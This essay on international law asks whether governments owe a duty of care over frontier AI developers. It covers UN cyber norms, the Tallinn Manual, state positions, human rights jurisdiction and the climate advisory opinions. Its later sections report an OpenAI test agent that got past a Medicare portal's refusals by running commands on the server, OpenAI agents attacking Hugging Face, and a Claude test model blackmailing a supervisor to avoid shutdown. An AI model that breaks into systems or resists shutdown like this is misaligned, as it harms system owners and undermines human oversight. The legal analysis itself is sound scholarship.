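Since 2013 states have argued at the United Nations about whether the duty of care that applies to smelters and fishing fleets also applies online. A flag state keeps a register of its ships, but no government keeps one of every computer in its territory or of what people do with it. The states had hackers in mind, not AI developers, but the debate is the closest governments have come to discussing a state's duty over software that does harm across a border.

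### The norm of 2015

In 2013 a UN group of government experts agreed that international law applies to states' use of information and communications technology. According to *International law* (Gronke and Steinbrecher 2026), a history of the UN talks, the group's report also contained some expectations about due diligence. In 2015 a successor group wrote that states "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts" committed with such technology.

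The experts put this sentence in a list of voluntary norms. *Due diligence in cyberspace* (Kastelic, 2021) explains that a state that ignores such a norm may face political criticism and unfriendly but lawful responses. It does not owe the reparation that it would owe for breaching a binding duty.

Another group of experts explained the norm in a 2021 United Nations report. They expect a state to act if it is aware, or is notified in good faith, that a wrongful act is coming from or passing through its territory. The state should take "all appropriate and reasonably available and feasible steps" to detect, investigate and address the problem. If it cannot cope alone, it may ask other governments or private companies for help. The affected state should notify the state where the activity comes from, which should acknowledge the notice. Acknowledging the notice does not mean accepting that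 it is true.

The experts added two limits. The first, which follows the Corfu Channel judgment, is that a state is not responsible for an incident merely because it originated there. The second is that governments are not expected to monitor everything on their networks. The second limit makes sense for ordinary internet traffic, because a government could not watch all of it and would invade people's privacy if it tried. It is less relevant to a few large AI developers at known addresses, because a government can ask them for safety reports without reading anyone's messages, although the norm does not require it to.

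The norm also deals mainly with activity that is already under way. States disagree about whether they must prevent harmful operations or only end them. CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, rejects a duty of prevention, while the African Union and Austria include prevention in their statements. On the narrower view, a government could meet the duty by cutting off an attacker's access to an AI model, even if it had never asked anyone to test it before release. The Prevention Articles require much more, because their duties begin before the activity does.

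### Governments that accept a binding duty

The same centre in Tallinn invited a group of international lawyers to restate the law on cyber operations. The resulting *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) treats due diligence as a binding obligation. Under Rule 6, a state must exercise due diligence in not allowing its territory, or cyber infrastructure under its government's control, to be used for operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them. Rule 7 requires the state to take all feasible measures to end such operations. The lawyers thought a state could breach the duty if it should have known of an operation, but they rejected a general duty of prevention. The manual is an expert opinion and does not bind states.

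Many governments have since taken a similar position. The CCDCOE lists twelve that endorse a binding duty of due diligence, including Australia, France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. In 2024 the African Union, which has 55 member states, adopted a common position that describes due diligence as an obligation to take feasible measures within a state's capacity.

Austria has been unusually specific in saying that it expects every state to build at least minimal government capacity to deal with cyber activities on its territory and, at the very least, to inform an injured state. In Austria's example, a criminal group encrypts a foreign ministry's files and demands a ransom. The victim state traces the attack to another country and notifies its government, which refuses to investigate. Austria considers that refusal a breach, even though nobody has shown that the government was involved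 in the attack.

### Governments that doubt it

New Zealand said in 2020 that it was not yet convinced that a specific cyber duty had become law. Britain argued in 2021 that the way states called the norm non-binding showed there was not enough practice to create a customary rule for cyberspace. That does not necessarily follow, because the same conduct can be covered by both a voluntary norm and a binding rule. States that call the norm voluntary may have agreed on wording that left the legal question open.

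Israel has given a more substantial reason. It argued that environmental law usually deals with harmful activities that the state controls or at least oversees, such as a polluting power plant, whereas cyberspace is mostly private. This is a good reason for caution about hackers, whom a government may be unable to find. It is less persuasive for a frontier AI developer, which, like a power plant, has managers and buildings and uses a lot of electricity.

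The United States has made statements that are hard to reconcile. In 2021 its UN mission declared, in remarks Kastelic quotes, that a state notified of "harmful activity emanating from its own territory" "must take reasonable steps to address it". But in its contribution that year to a UN compendium of legal positions, it wrote that it had not identified the state practice, or the acceptance of a legal duty, that would make due diligence a general obligation of international law. The American denial is broader than the British one because it is not confined to cyberspace. A claimant could expect the United States to repeat it in a dispute about AI.

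This position is awkward for the United States, which relied on similar duties against Britain over the Alabama, against Mexico over Byron Janes and against Iran over its embassy. Two American lawyers, Jensen and Watts, reviewed this history and concluded that it favours the United States once again recognising due diligence as a general obligation. The United States could answer that those cases concerned neutrality, foreigners within a state's territory and diplomats, and that none established a duty covering every kind of harm.

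China's position is harder to classify. It said in 2021 that no state "shall knowingly allow" the use of its territory, or of facilities and data under its government's control, for activities that undermine national security or interests. The word "shall" suggests an obligation, but China has also called for new binding rules, so it may have been describing law it wants rather than existing law. The word "interests" also makes the range of harm very broad.

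The disagreement depends largely on whether a duty for cyberspace would be new. If it would be, supporters must show that states generally follow and accept it, and a government that has objected from the start may not be bound by it. If the Corfu Channel duty is a general rule that applies to any technology, supporters don't need separate cyber practice, and an objection made in 2021 comes seventy years too late. The second view fits how international law usually treats new inventions. The ban on attacking neighbouring states, for example, covers drones without a new treaty. But the ICJ stated the duty in a case about mines that the coastal state knew of, so supporters still have to explain how much of it applies to a privately run computer service.

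In *‘Cyber Due Diligence’*, Coco and de Souza Dias describe a patchwork of protective duties from different parts of international law that require states to be diligent online. They criticise the assumption that states have no such duty unless they have agreed to a single cyber rule. Costa Rica's 2023 statement likewise treats the Corfu Channel duty, the duty to prevent significant transboundary harm and human rights duties as separate obligations. A claimant who failed on one could therefore still succeed on another.

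UN negotiations have not resolved the dispute. A working group on cyber security was open to all member states from 2021 to 2025, but Gronke and Steinbrecher report that the states could not agree on whether the duty is binding or exactly what it covers. A permanent UN forum, the Global Mechanism, replaced the group and first met on 30 March 2026. The African countries emphasised due diligence there again. Finland said that more than half of the UN's members had now set out their views on international law in cyberspace, according to Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism on ICT* (2026).

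### Can a private company commit the wrongful act?

The 2015 wording is hard to apply to companies' conduct because only a breach by a state counts as an internationally wrongful act, so a private company normally cannot commit one. Read literally, the norm requires a government to stop a foreign intelligence service from using servers in its territory, but not a criminal gang or a careless developer.

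The 2021 experts did not want that result. They wrote that a state should not let "another State or non-State actor" use its territory to commit internationally wrongful acts. Kastelic points out that this contradicts the legal meaning of "internationally wrongful acts". He proposes replacing that term with the Corfu Channel wording, "acts contrary to the rights of other States", which can include private conduct.

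Under the Tallinn Manual, the duty covers a private act only if the act would have been unlawful had the territorial state done it. Suppose a private company's AI agent accidentally deletes patient records at a foreign hospital. Many governments would call that a violation of sovereignty if a state did it. Britain does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule that a cyber operation can violate. It has said that a hostile cyber operation against another state's essential medical services could breach the ban on intervention, but intervention requires coercion, and an accidental deletion is not coercive. The duty could therefore cover the incident on one government's view of the law but not on another's.

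A chatbot that gives one person dangerous medical advice is an even harder case, because the advice probably does not violate any right of that person's state.

A claim over AI may therefore fit better under the duty to prevent transboundary harm, which depends on the harm and not on whether the company's conduct would be unlawful for a state. The Prevention Articles cover only physical consequences, but Costa Rica argues that the customary duty also covers non-physical harm, including online incitement to violence and disinformation. The Czech Republic, writing about cyber due diligence in general, would include serious interference with critical infrastructure even when it causes no physical damage. Few governments have gone as far as Costa Rica, so its position is better evidence of how the law might develop than of what it already requires.

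### One harmful output and six countries

Even if a duty exists, a claimant has to decide which state owed it. Suppose a company headquartered in California trains a model in the United Arab Emirates and runs it in a data centre in Norway. An Irish firm builds the model into an agent that manages computer networks. A customer in Brazil tells the agent to free storage space, and the agent deletes a Kenyan hospital's patient records.

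The American government could have required the company to test how its model behaves with access to other people's files, and could now order it to withdraw the model. The United Arab Emirates could have attached conditions to the use of the training site, but the training ended months before the accident and the command did not come from there. Norway has power over the machines that produced the command, but its officials would have had no reason to suspect anything until someone told them. Ireland could have regulated the permissions that the software firm gave its agent. Brazil had little to regulate, because its resident typed a harmless instruction. Kenya could have required the hospital to keep backups, but it is also the state that was harmed.

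A lawyer could connect these governments to the accident through territory, jurisdiction over the company, control of the activity, or the place of effects.

The UN norm is based on territory and covers acts "emanating from or transiting through" a state. Norway has the clearest territorial link, and Ireland or Brazil may have one too if the instructions passed through computers there. The developer's home state might have none. The company could move its work from Norway to another country within minutes, and the main territorial link would move with it, a weakness that hackers already exploit. Kastelic doubts that a transit state can know or do much about an attack when only a small part of the attack crosses its networks.

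If the test is jurisdiction over the company, the relevant state is the United States. The Prevention Articles cover activities in a state's territory or otherwise under its jurisdiction or control, which could include some of what a company does abroad. Most governments' cyber statements are narrower. The African Union refers to territory under a state's jurisdiction or control, and Denmark to cyber infrastructure under its effective control. The Czech Republic's 2024 statement refers to activities in cyberspace under a state's jurisdiction, which fits a developer's home state better, but it then returns to operations from or through the state's territory. International law generally permits a state to regulate its companies' conduct abroad, but this permission is not yet a duty.

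Control of the activity depends on who could have prevented or stopped the accident. This criterion resembles the capacity-to-influence test from the Bosnian Genocide case, and several states may meet it to different degrees. The American government has the most control if it can make the company change or withdraw the model everywhere. This link reflects practical power better than a server's location does, but it is less predictable, and governments have seldom accepted it as sufficient by itself.

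The effects occur in Kenya, which gives Kenya a reason to complain and may let it apply its own law to the company. Their location does not show which other government failed.

### Three ways to supply a model

The links lead to different states depending on how people get the model.

| Link | Served from the home state | Served from a foreign data centre | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | Home state | Host state | State where the copy runs |
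| Jurisdiction over the company | Home state | Home state over the developer, host state over the data centre's operator | Home state, over the developer only |
| Control of the activity | Home state, through the developer | Home state and host state | Home state before release, then mainly the state where the copy runs |
| Place of effects | Victim's state | Victim's state | Victim's state |

**AI served from the developer's home state**

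In November 2025 the American developer Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its model Claude against foreign governments and critical infrastructure. The company was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak 2026) reports that the model carried out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the operation without human guidance.

If the servers were in the United States, three of the four links are to that country. The problem with the term "wrongful act" also largely disappears, because an attack by a Chinese state group could be a wrongful act of China. The United States would then have had a separate responsibility to stop the attack once it knew about it. I see no sign that it failed to do so, since Anthropic discovered the campaign itself and closed the accounts. If the company had told the government and neither had acted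 to stop the attack, the victims' states would have had a strong argument under the norm.

The United States could hardly have claimed that it lacked the means. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe a later American export-control directive, in force when they wrote in July 2026, that made Anthropic suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models. In practice, this disabled the models for every customer. The directive shows that a home state can stop a hosted service quickly, but not that it must do so for the benefit of people abroad.

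**Served from a foreign data centre.** In the Kenyan hospital case, Kenya's legal argument is easiest against Norway, which accepts that the duty is binding and that a state can breach it if that state should have known of the operation. But Norway had no part in designing the agent and probably had no warning. Kenya's factual case is stronger against the United States, which had power over the developer but denies that a general duty exists.

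Norway's position would change if Kenya informed the Norwegian government that the agent was still deleting records and provided evidence identifying the data centre. Norway should then investigate and, if the evidence is sound, have the operator suspend the service. If Norway ignored the message for a week, it would be in breach on its own understanding of the law, provided Kenya could overcome the difficulty about accidental acts. The developer might meanwhile move the agent to servers in another country, and Kenya would then have to notify that country's government, which an order from the developer's home state would make unnecessary.

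The 2021 experts suggested that states hosting infrastructure that serves other countries could encourage cross-border cooperation with its owners and operators. For an AI service, that could mean agreeing in advance whom a foreign government should call and who may switch the model off. The experts described this cooperation as a way to protect the infrastructure from attack, not as a duty to supervise what customers run on it.

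When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a copy. If a criminal in Peru downloads them and attacks a bank in Spain from his own computer, Peru has the territorial link and the best chance of stopping him. The developer can't recall the copy, so its home state can't require it to. Any failure by the home state must have happened earlier, when it allowed the release.

The cyber norm is a poor basis for a claim about that earlier decision. When the developer published the weights, nobody was attacking Spain, and a download is not itself a wrongful act. Spain would have to rely on the duty to prevent transboundary harm and show that a careful government would have assessed the model before release. The case of the Alabama, which left Liverpool unarmed, is partly comparable, but Britain had specific warnings about that ship. A government that lets a company publish weights usually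 knows only that some of the many users will probably misuse them.

A model with published weights is easier to control when people use it through a hosted service. Google reported that APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, had attacked Ukrainian targets with malware that queried an open model through the American company Hugging Face. Security researchers identified the model as one of the Qwen series, developed by the Chinese company Alibaba. China had jurisdiction over Alibaba but could not withdraw the model, while the United States had jurisdiction over Hugging Face, which passed on the malware's requests. Ukraine would therefore have done better to ask the United States than China to cut off the hackers' access.

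In all three cases, more than one government can have a duty, and each is responsible for what it could have done. Basing the duty on territory works reasonably well for stopping an attack in progress but badly for requiring safety tests, because the state where the servers are located often lacks power over the model's design. A rule on AI developers would therefore need to refer expressly to jurisdiction over the company, which most governments' cyber statements do not do.

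### Human rights claims by victims abroad

The hospital's patients might bring their own case instead of waiting for Kenya to act. Most human rights treaties protect only people within a state's jurisdiction, so the patients would have to show that jurisdiction can extend to people in another country who are harmed by an activity the state failed to regulate. International bodies disagree about whether it can.

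The Inter-American Court of Human Rights took the broadest view of jurisdiction over people harmed abroad in its advisory opinion OC-23/17 of November 2017. Colombia had asked about large construction projects that might damage the Caribbean environment. The court advised that people harmed abroad come within the jurisdiction of the state where the harm originated if that state has effective control over the activity and there is a causal link between what happened in its territory and the violation of their rights. The state does not have to control the victims or the place where they live.

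The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child applied this reasoning to climate change in *Sacchi* in 2021. Sixteen children had complained that Argentina, Brazil, France, Germany and Turkey were not doing enough to cut emissions. The committee accepted that children abroad could be within those states' jurisdiction, because the states could regulate the sources of the emissions and the harm was foreseeable. It then rejected the complaints because the children had not first gone to the national courts.

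On 9 April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights reached the opposite conclusion in *Duarte Agostinho*. Six young people in Portugal had complained about emissions from Portugal and 32 other countries. They argued that the other 32 governments controlled their interests, though not the territory where they lived. The court held that jurisdiction under the European Convention requires control over a place or a person, and that control over a person's interests is not enough. Otherwise, it reasoned, a state could owe duties to people almost anywhere in the world and could not foresee how far those duties went. It dismissed the claims against the 32 countries for lack of jurisdiction, and the claim against Portugal because the applicants had not used the Portuguese courts.

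The judges' concern about unlimited liability also applies to AI, since a popular model may have users in nearly every country. But the Inter-American test limits liability by requiring a claimant to show that the state controlled the activity and that the activity was causally linked to the injury. Those conditions are easier to apply to one developer's agent than to greenhouse gases from millions of sources, so a court could accept a claim about the agent without accepting every climate claim.

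The European decision would probably defeat a claim by the Kenyan patients against Norway or Ireland in Strasbourg. A child among them might still, after trying the Irish courts, complain about Ireland to the Committee on the Rights of the Child, whose complaints procedure Ireland has accepted. The committee's views are not binding in the way a judgment is. Nobody could use that procedure against the United States, which has never ratified the children's rights convention.

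The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights binds the United States. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee interpreted it as requiring states to regulate activities, including those of companies based in their territory, that have a direct and reasonably foreseeable effect on the right to life of people abroad. That interpretation would cover many frontier developers, but the United States rejects it. Under Article 2, each party must respect the rights of people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction", and the American government has insisted since at least 1995 that both conditions must be met. This reading would exclude people outside US territory, such as a patient in Nairobi.

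*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that the right to life already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. It answers the objection that nobody can estimate the probability by relying on the precautionary principle, which it regards as a general principle of law, though some governments would dispute that status. The argument partly avoids the problem of victims abroad. Extinction would also kill people in the developer's home state, so residents there could complain without proving that the treaty protects foreigners. The argument is less useful for an accident whose victims are all in another country.

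The United States restated its opposition to wider duties in December 2025, when it explained its positions on UN human rights resolutions. The disarmament campaigner Ray Acheson summarised and criticised the explanation in *US Mission to the UN Takes Aim at Human Rights, Gender, Disarmament*, published in January 2026. According to Acheson, the United States denied that states have duties abroad under the covenant on economic and social rights, and that private actors have any duties under human rights law. The denial about private actors would not affect claims about a government's own failure to regulate. The United States also maintained that no international body can impose centralised mandates or global governance regimes that constrain AI.

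## The climate opinions and the International Law Commission's new study, 2024 to 2026

Kenya could identify the software that deleted its hospital's records, but a Pacific island losing land to the sea has no single culprit, because every country emits greenhouse gases and most emissions come from private companies and households. In 2024 and 2025, international judges advised that governments must still take care to limit those emissions. The International Law Commission has also begun to study what kind of rule due diligence is, an important question for activities that no treaty covers.

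### A stringent standard

The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea gave its opinion on 21 May 2024, at the request of a commission of small island states. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea does not mention climate change, but it defines marine pollution as putting harmful substances or energy into the sea. The judges held that carbon dioxide and the heat it traps both fit this definition. An old treaty can cover a new danger in this way only if its wording is broad enough, and this definition would be of little use to somebody harmed by a chatbot's advice.

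The Tribunal thought due diligence particularly relevant where private actors carry out most of the harmful activity. Due diligence requires a government to pass laws, enforce them and check that the system works. The Tribunal called the standard "stringent" because of the high risk of serious and irreversible harm, and said it could be stricter still for cross-border pollution. CISDL, a research centre for sustainable development law, notes that the standard relies on the best available science.

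The ICJ issued its own advisory opinion on 23 July 2025. It said it should "ascribe great weight" to the Tribunal's reading of the Convention, according to UCLouvain's *ICJ, Advisory Opinion of 23 July 2025, Obligations of States*. Its remarks on customary law matter more for AI. The Court held that the customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm also protects the climate system, even though the damage comes from many sources.

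The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) ties the duty to a risk of significant harm, which depends on how foreseeable and severe the harm is. A state must then take appropriate measures, including regulating private operators and enforcing the rules. It must consider scientific and technological information and cannot wait for full certainty. International standards are also relevant, including some decisions by conferences of treaty members. States with greater capabilities must do more, but a poor country cannot claim a general exemption.

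Ridings reports that the Court wanted judges to determine objectively what diligence requires in a particular situation, so a minister's sincere belief that he had done enough would not be decisive. She also points out that neither the Court nor the Tribunal explained what a "stringent" standard requires beyond an ordinary one. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights used the words "heightened" and "enhanced" in its 2025 climate opinion, but these terms do little to clarify the difference.

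### Producers as well as users

The ICJ considered the production of fossil fuels as well as their use, so a state's duty to regulate private emitters extends beyond the companies that release the gas directly. The court said that a state's failure to act could include granting exploration licences or paying subsidies.

This could help a claimant in an AI case. Customers burn much exported oil far from where companies extract it, so a producing state may have to consider what people abroad will do with the product. A developer's home state could make the same excuse as an oil exporter, that the harm happens where the users are. The comparison is limited because burning oil always releases carbon dioxide, whereas most people who use an AI model harm nobody.

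### One claim among many polluters

A claimant can show that a state breached its duty without proving that the state's carelessness caused a particular flood. Causation matters mainly for reparation, where the ICJ kept the test that defeated Bosnia's claim for compensation in 2007. That test requires a sufficiently direct and certain causal link, but the court considered it flexible enough for climate damage.

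The Court divided causation into two steps. A claimant must first connect an event, such as a drought, to climate change, and scientists can often help with that. The claimant must then show to what extent the damage is due to a particular state or group of states, which a court has to decide case by case.

An injured state may bring a claim against any one of the responsible states, so a defendant cannot avoid responsibility by pointing out that other countries also emitted. Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*, a law firm's note, adds that states owe these duties to the international community as a whole. A state that has suffered no damage can therefore demand that a breach stop, though it cannot claim compensation for itself.

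Suppose a storm made worse by climate change does $1 billion of damage to an island, and a state that failed to regulate its companies has produced 5 per cent of the world's emissions. The island could bring a claim against that state alone. The Court did not say whether the island should recover $50 million, some other sum or nothing. Some of the emissions would have occurred even under careful regulation, so 5 per cent may be the wrong starting point.

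The International Court of Justice made no finding against any country, and it expressly left causation and the division of responsibility between states to later cases. Scientists can estimate each country's share of emissions, but Dunne, Gabbatiss and Lempriere (2025), in *ICJ*, were too confident about the law when they reported that climate harms can be clearly linked to major emitters and fossil fuel producers.

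The Court also left open when each state's duty began. The answer may depend on when the relevant customary rule emerged and when scientists understood the danger well enough. A claim about AI would raise a similar difficulty, because informed people still disagree about the gravest risks. The Court declined to consider whether states must pay for damage from lawful acts, so a government that had taken proper care might still owe compensation under another rule.

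### How governments have responded

The opinions are not binding, so their effect depends largely on what governments do with them. Vanuatu, which had led the campaign for the ICJ's opinion, drafted a follow-up General Assembly resolution in early 2026. The United States urged other governments to press Vanuatu to withdraw the draft. In January, President Trump had ordered the United States to withdraw from dozens of international bodies and agreements, including the UN climate convention and the International Law Commission.

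Leaving the climate treaties would not free the United States from customary law. The Court said that treaties and custom exist separately, and it rejected the argument that the climate treaties generally displace other rules. A state that complies with the treaties probably meets its customary duties too. A state outside them may meet those duties as well, but it has to show that its policies are good enough. A government that stays out of an agreement and has no comparable policy would struggle to do that.

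The Court could refer to equivalent policies because the climate treaties already existed. There is no widely accepted AI treaty against which a court could compare the policies of a developer's home state.

### What kind of rule is it?

The climate opinions apply due diligence without settling what kind of rule it is. Some lawyers consider it a free-standing duty, which a state can breach even if no more specific rule covers the activity, and can cite the Corfu Channel judgment. Others describe it as a general principle, or as only a standard of care within other duties, such as the duty to prevent environmental harm.

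Neil McDonald argued in a 2019 article, *The Role of Due Diligence in International Law*, that no general principle of due diligence exists. He thought a lawyer must start with a particular obligation and ask whether it requires diligence, and how much. The ICJ's climate opinion mostly fits this approach, since the Court began with the duty to prevent environmental harm and then used diligence to measure compliance. McDonald's position is also the more cautious reading of the older cases, because states may have to take care in protecting embassies and controlling smelter fumes without having a general duty of diligence.

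Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2021) offers the opposing proposal in *Due diligence as a secondary rule of general international law*. He would make due diligence a secondary rule, part of the general law of responsibility, for cases about private actors. The ILC discussed the idea while preparing its articles on state responsibility but left it out. Mackenzie-Gray Scott points out that the ILC built several other secondary rules by generalising from primary ones, so it could have done the same with due diligence.

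He had some practice to generalise from, including a British instruction to consular officers, known from a 1913 letter, that a government unable to control insurgents was not liable for their damage unless it had been negligent. But that instruction concerned one kind of claim, and he presents his rule as a direction for future practice. It would be hard to persuade a court that the rule is already law. Oyarzábal reports that most governments making submissions to the ICJ in the climate case connected due diligence with primary obligations in some way.

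### The Commission's study

The ILC added due diligence to its programme in May 2025 and appointed Ridings to lead the study. Her first report (A/CN.4/792, 4 March 2026) traces the concept from the nineteenth century to the present, by period and by field of law. It also discusses what form the final text might take.

A study group of the International Law Association, a private body of lawyers, had already attempted this task. In *ILA Study Group on Due Diligence in International Law First Report*, French and Stephens (2014) asked whether different areas of law share a common understanding of due diligence. Oyarzábal says the group stopped work because it had no workable method for comparing those areas.

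Ridings introduced her report on 29 June 2026, and the Commission debated it from 30 June to 6 July, according to the International Law Commission's *Seventy-seventh Session (2026) Daily Bulletin* (2026). She summed up the debate on 7 July. The Commission sent no draft text to its drafting committee, so it has not yet taken a position on any of the disputed questions.

On 6 July, Oyarzábal asked his colleagues to consider whether due diligence really depends on territory. Huber had based the duty on sovereignty over land, and the ICJ did much the same in Corfu Channel. That basis suits cyberspace poorly, because a harmful act there may have no obvious location. Oyarzábal contrasted this territorial approach with the Inter-American Court's test of effective control, and with a 2025 resolution in which the Institut de Droit International, a learned society, discussed sovereignty and due diligence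 without mentioning territory or borders. If the Commission also moved away from territory, a developer could not weaken its home state's duty by renting servers abroad.

Oyarzábal's remarks on private actors were more tentative. Ridings has limited the study to what states owe, but he doubted whether states' duties can be clearly separated from those of companies. He noted that human rights bodies increasingly expect governments to regulate businesses to prevent violations abroad. He wanted the Commission to examine whether a government that fails to do so breaches a duty of its own, or whether rules on aid or assistance might apply. The second possibility looks weak for AI, because Article 16 of the ILC's articles covers a state that helps another state to break the law. It would not normally apply to a government that merely failed to regulate a private developer.

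He also suggested sorting out the terminology by treating a broad rule against allowing harmful activities as the foundation and the duty to prevent environmental harm as one specialised version of it. Due diligence would then measure whether a state had complied with that duty. This tidy scheme would still leave open the hard question for AI, which is whether the broad rule has a version for software.

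The General Assembly's legal committee, the Sixth Committee, considered the Commission's work in four meetings from 26 to 28 October 2026, according to the UN Sixth Committee's *Report of the International Law Commission* (2026). Every UN member can speak there, so the United States could still take part despite its order on the Commission. Ridings explains in *International Law Commission* that governments have also been asked for examples of their practice to help with the second report. Their answers could matter more than general praise or criticism of the study, because a government that says it regulates AI companies to comply with an international duty would supply evidence of custom. Calling the same regulation voluntary would weaken the case for a customary duty.

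### The consequences for an activity without a treaty

A free-standing duty would be the most useful outcome for people harmed by AI. Kenya, for example, would not need an AI treaty or proof that states already follow a special rule about AI. It would have to show that the developer's home state knew, or perhaps should have known, of a danger to Kenya's rights and failed to take reasonable steps. But Ridings has asked which rights trigger such a duty, and the answer could decide the case. Oyarzábal reports that several governments argued in the climate proceedings for a duty that extends beyond environmental harm and does not require the harm to be significant. Such a duty would cover more AI accidents.

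A general principle would help Kenya in a different way, because Kenya would not have to prove the general practice that custom requires. Lawyers can derive such a principle from rules that national legal systems share, so Kenya might rely on the widespread domestic rule that people must not carelessly injure others. But courts mostly use general principles to fill gaps, and they might hesitate to make a major power pay based on so broad an idea.

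If due diligence is only a measure of care, the stringent standard from the climate opinions would help Kenya only after it had shown that another duty covers the accident. The obvious candidate is the duty to prevent transboundary harm, but the version in the Prevention Articles covers only physical consequences. Human rights treaties are another possible source, but they may exclude victims abroad.

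A secondary rule might connect a careless government more closely to a developer's conduct, and so make it easier for Kenya to claim for the full damage. But Kenya would still have to show that the conduct violated an international obligation, because a rule about responsibility does not itself prohibit anything.

Most governments and the ICJ have so far treated diligence as part of primary obligations, so the Commission will probably do the same, at least for environmental law. It could also recognise a separate Corfu Channel duty. Ridings has already identified both forms in state practice. A text that included both would leave room for claims about AI without specifying how a court should decide them.

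## Frontier AI tested against the duty, 2023 to 2026

No court has decided whether a government must regulate its frontier AI developers to protect people abroad, but some lawyers argue that such a duty already exists. Their arguments can now be tested against a real incident, because in June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website.

### Precaution and the right to life

Druzin and colleagues argue that the right to life, read with precaution as a general principle of law, requires states to regulate AI now. Their argument starts from the possibility of human extinction, which would be irreversible. Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause it, but they generally accept that the risk is above zero.

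The evidence cited for the risk includes a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers in language technology agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as a nuclear war. The survey did not measure how probable they thought this was, so it shows little more than that many experts took the danger seriously.

The legal step is easier to attack. Druzin and colleagues rely on precaution as a general principle, so they do not have to prove that states already regulate extinction risk because they think the law requires it, which very few do. But governments disagree about whether precaution is a legal rule. The United States has long called it an approach to policy. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber made it part of a sponsoring state's duty, but saw only a trend towards a customary rule. Druzin and colleagues accept that lawyers still dispute its exact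 scope.

They also note that the AI convention the Council of Europe adopted in May 2024 does not deal with extinction, and they want human rights law to fill the gap. A government could reply that states had just negotiated a treaty on AI and did not promise what the argument requires. This reply has limited force, because the European Court of Human Rights has applied the right to life to dangers the European Convention on Human Rights does not mention, such as a rubbish tip.

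Uncertainty about the risk is a bigger problem. The Italian waste case concerned known carcinogens, whereas experts still dispute the risk of extinction from AI. A precautionary approach reduces the evidence a claimant needs, but some is still required. The seabed judges accepted plausible signs of danger as enough, and experiments in which AI models deceive their testers might qualify. A court might more readily accept a claim about deaths on a smaller scale, such as those caused by an AI agent disabling a hospital, because it would require less speculation.

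Even a court that accepted the whole argument would let governments choose their methods. States have not agreed on goals for AI comparable to the temperature goals behind the Swiss judgment, so a government that made developers publish safety plans could claim it had done enough. The argument is strongest against a government that has no rules for AI developers.

### Agents that act unpredictably

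The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies, argued more cautiously in *Governing AI Agents Globally* (Just Security, 2025) that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow people to develop and deploy AI agents in their territory. The duty would cover harm to foreign states, companies and individuals, whether caused by malfunction or misuse.

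This argument is less speculative, because AI agents have already caused harm across borders, but its legal basis is no more secure. The United States denies that a general duty of due diligence exists, and the UN cyber norms that the Partnership also relies on are voluntary. The Partnership recommends testing before and after release, limits on what an agent can do, and human oversight of important decisions. It presents these as good practice without claiming that existing law requires them, so a government could accept the duty and still reject all of them.

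The Partnership also concedes that an agent's actions are not directly attributable to a state, and that states usually answer for foreseeable harm, which may exclude an agent's unpredictable acts. It is right about attribution for a private company's agent, but it concedes too much about foreseeability. Turkish officials could not have predicted when the methane at Ümraniye would explode, but they knew that it might. Similarly, a government does not have to predict which website an agent will break into if it should know that agents with certain tools sometimes break into websites. The Partnership itself cites Anthropic's report that, in a test with an invented company, its model Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a supervisor to avoid being shut down. The report was public evidence in 2025 that an agent might cause harm that nobody had requested.

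### The intrusion of 18 June 2026

Researchers use the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, to look up totals such as government spending on a type of treatment. In June 2026 OpenAI was running an internal test in which an agent had to research medical spending. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

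The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare portal. When the portal refused some of its requests, it found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. This happened on 18 June in the United States, which was early on 19 June in eastern Australia.

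OpenAI did not notice the Medicare intrusion until after a much larger incident. From 11 to 13 July, agents in one of its hacking evaluations attacked Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI then reviewed the records of earlier tests and had documented the Medicare intrusion by 12 August.

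OpenAI told Australia on 10 September by emailing an address for public reports of security problems. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, saw the email the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. Australian officials did not fully understand what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September, according to a Vietnamese newspaper report, Báo Quảng Ninh's *Thủ tướng Australia cảnh cáo OpenAI*. Two days after the briefing, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the incident in New York. OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

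The damage was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the company described the information the agent accessed as aggregate health statistics and internal file names. The government has since published the data.

The United States is the obvious state for Australia to complain about, because it has jurisdiction over OpenAI and, unlike in the Kenyan hospital example, no customer or foreign software firm was involved. The Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* points out that nobody suggests the US government ordered the intrusion. The intrusion was therefore not an act of the US government, and Australia would have to rely on that government's own failure to take care.

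### Which Australian right?

To use the Corfu Channel rule, Australia would first have to identify a right that the intrusion infringed. The best candidate is sovereignty over its government's computers. The agent entered a government server without permission and wrote a file to it.

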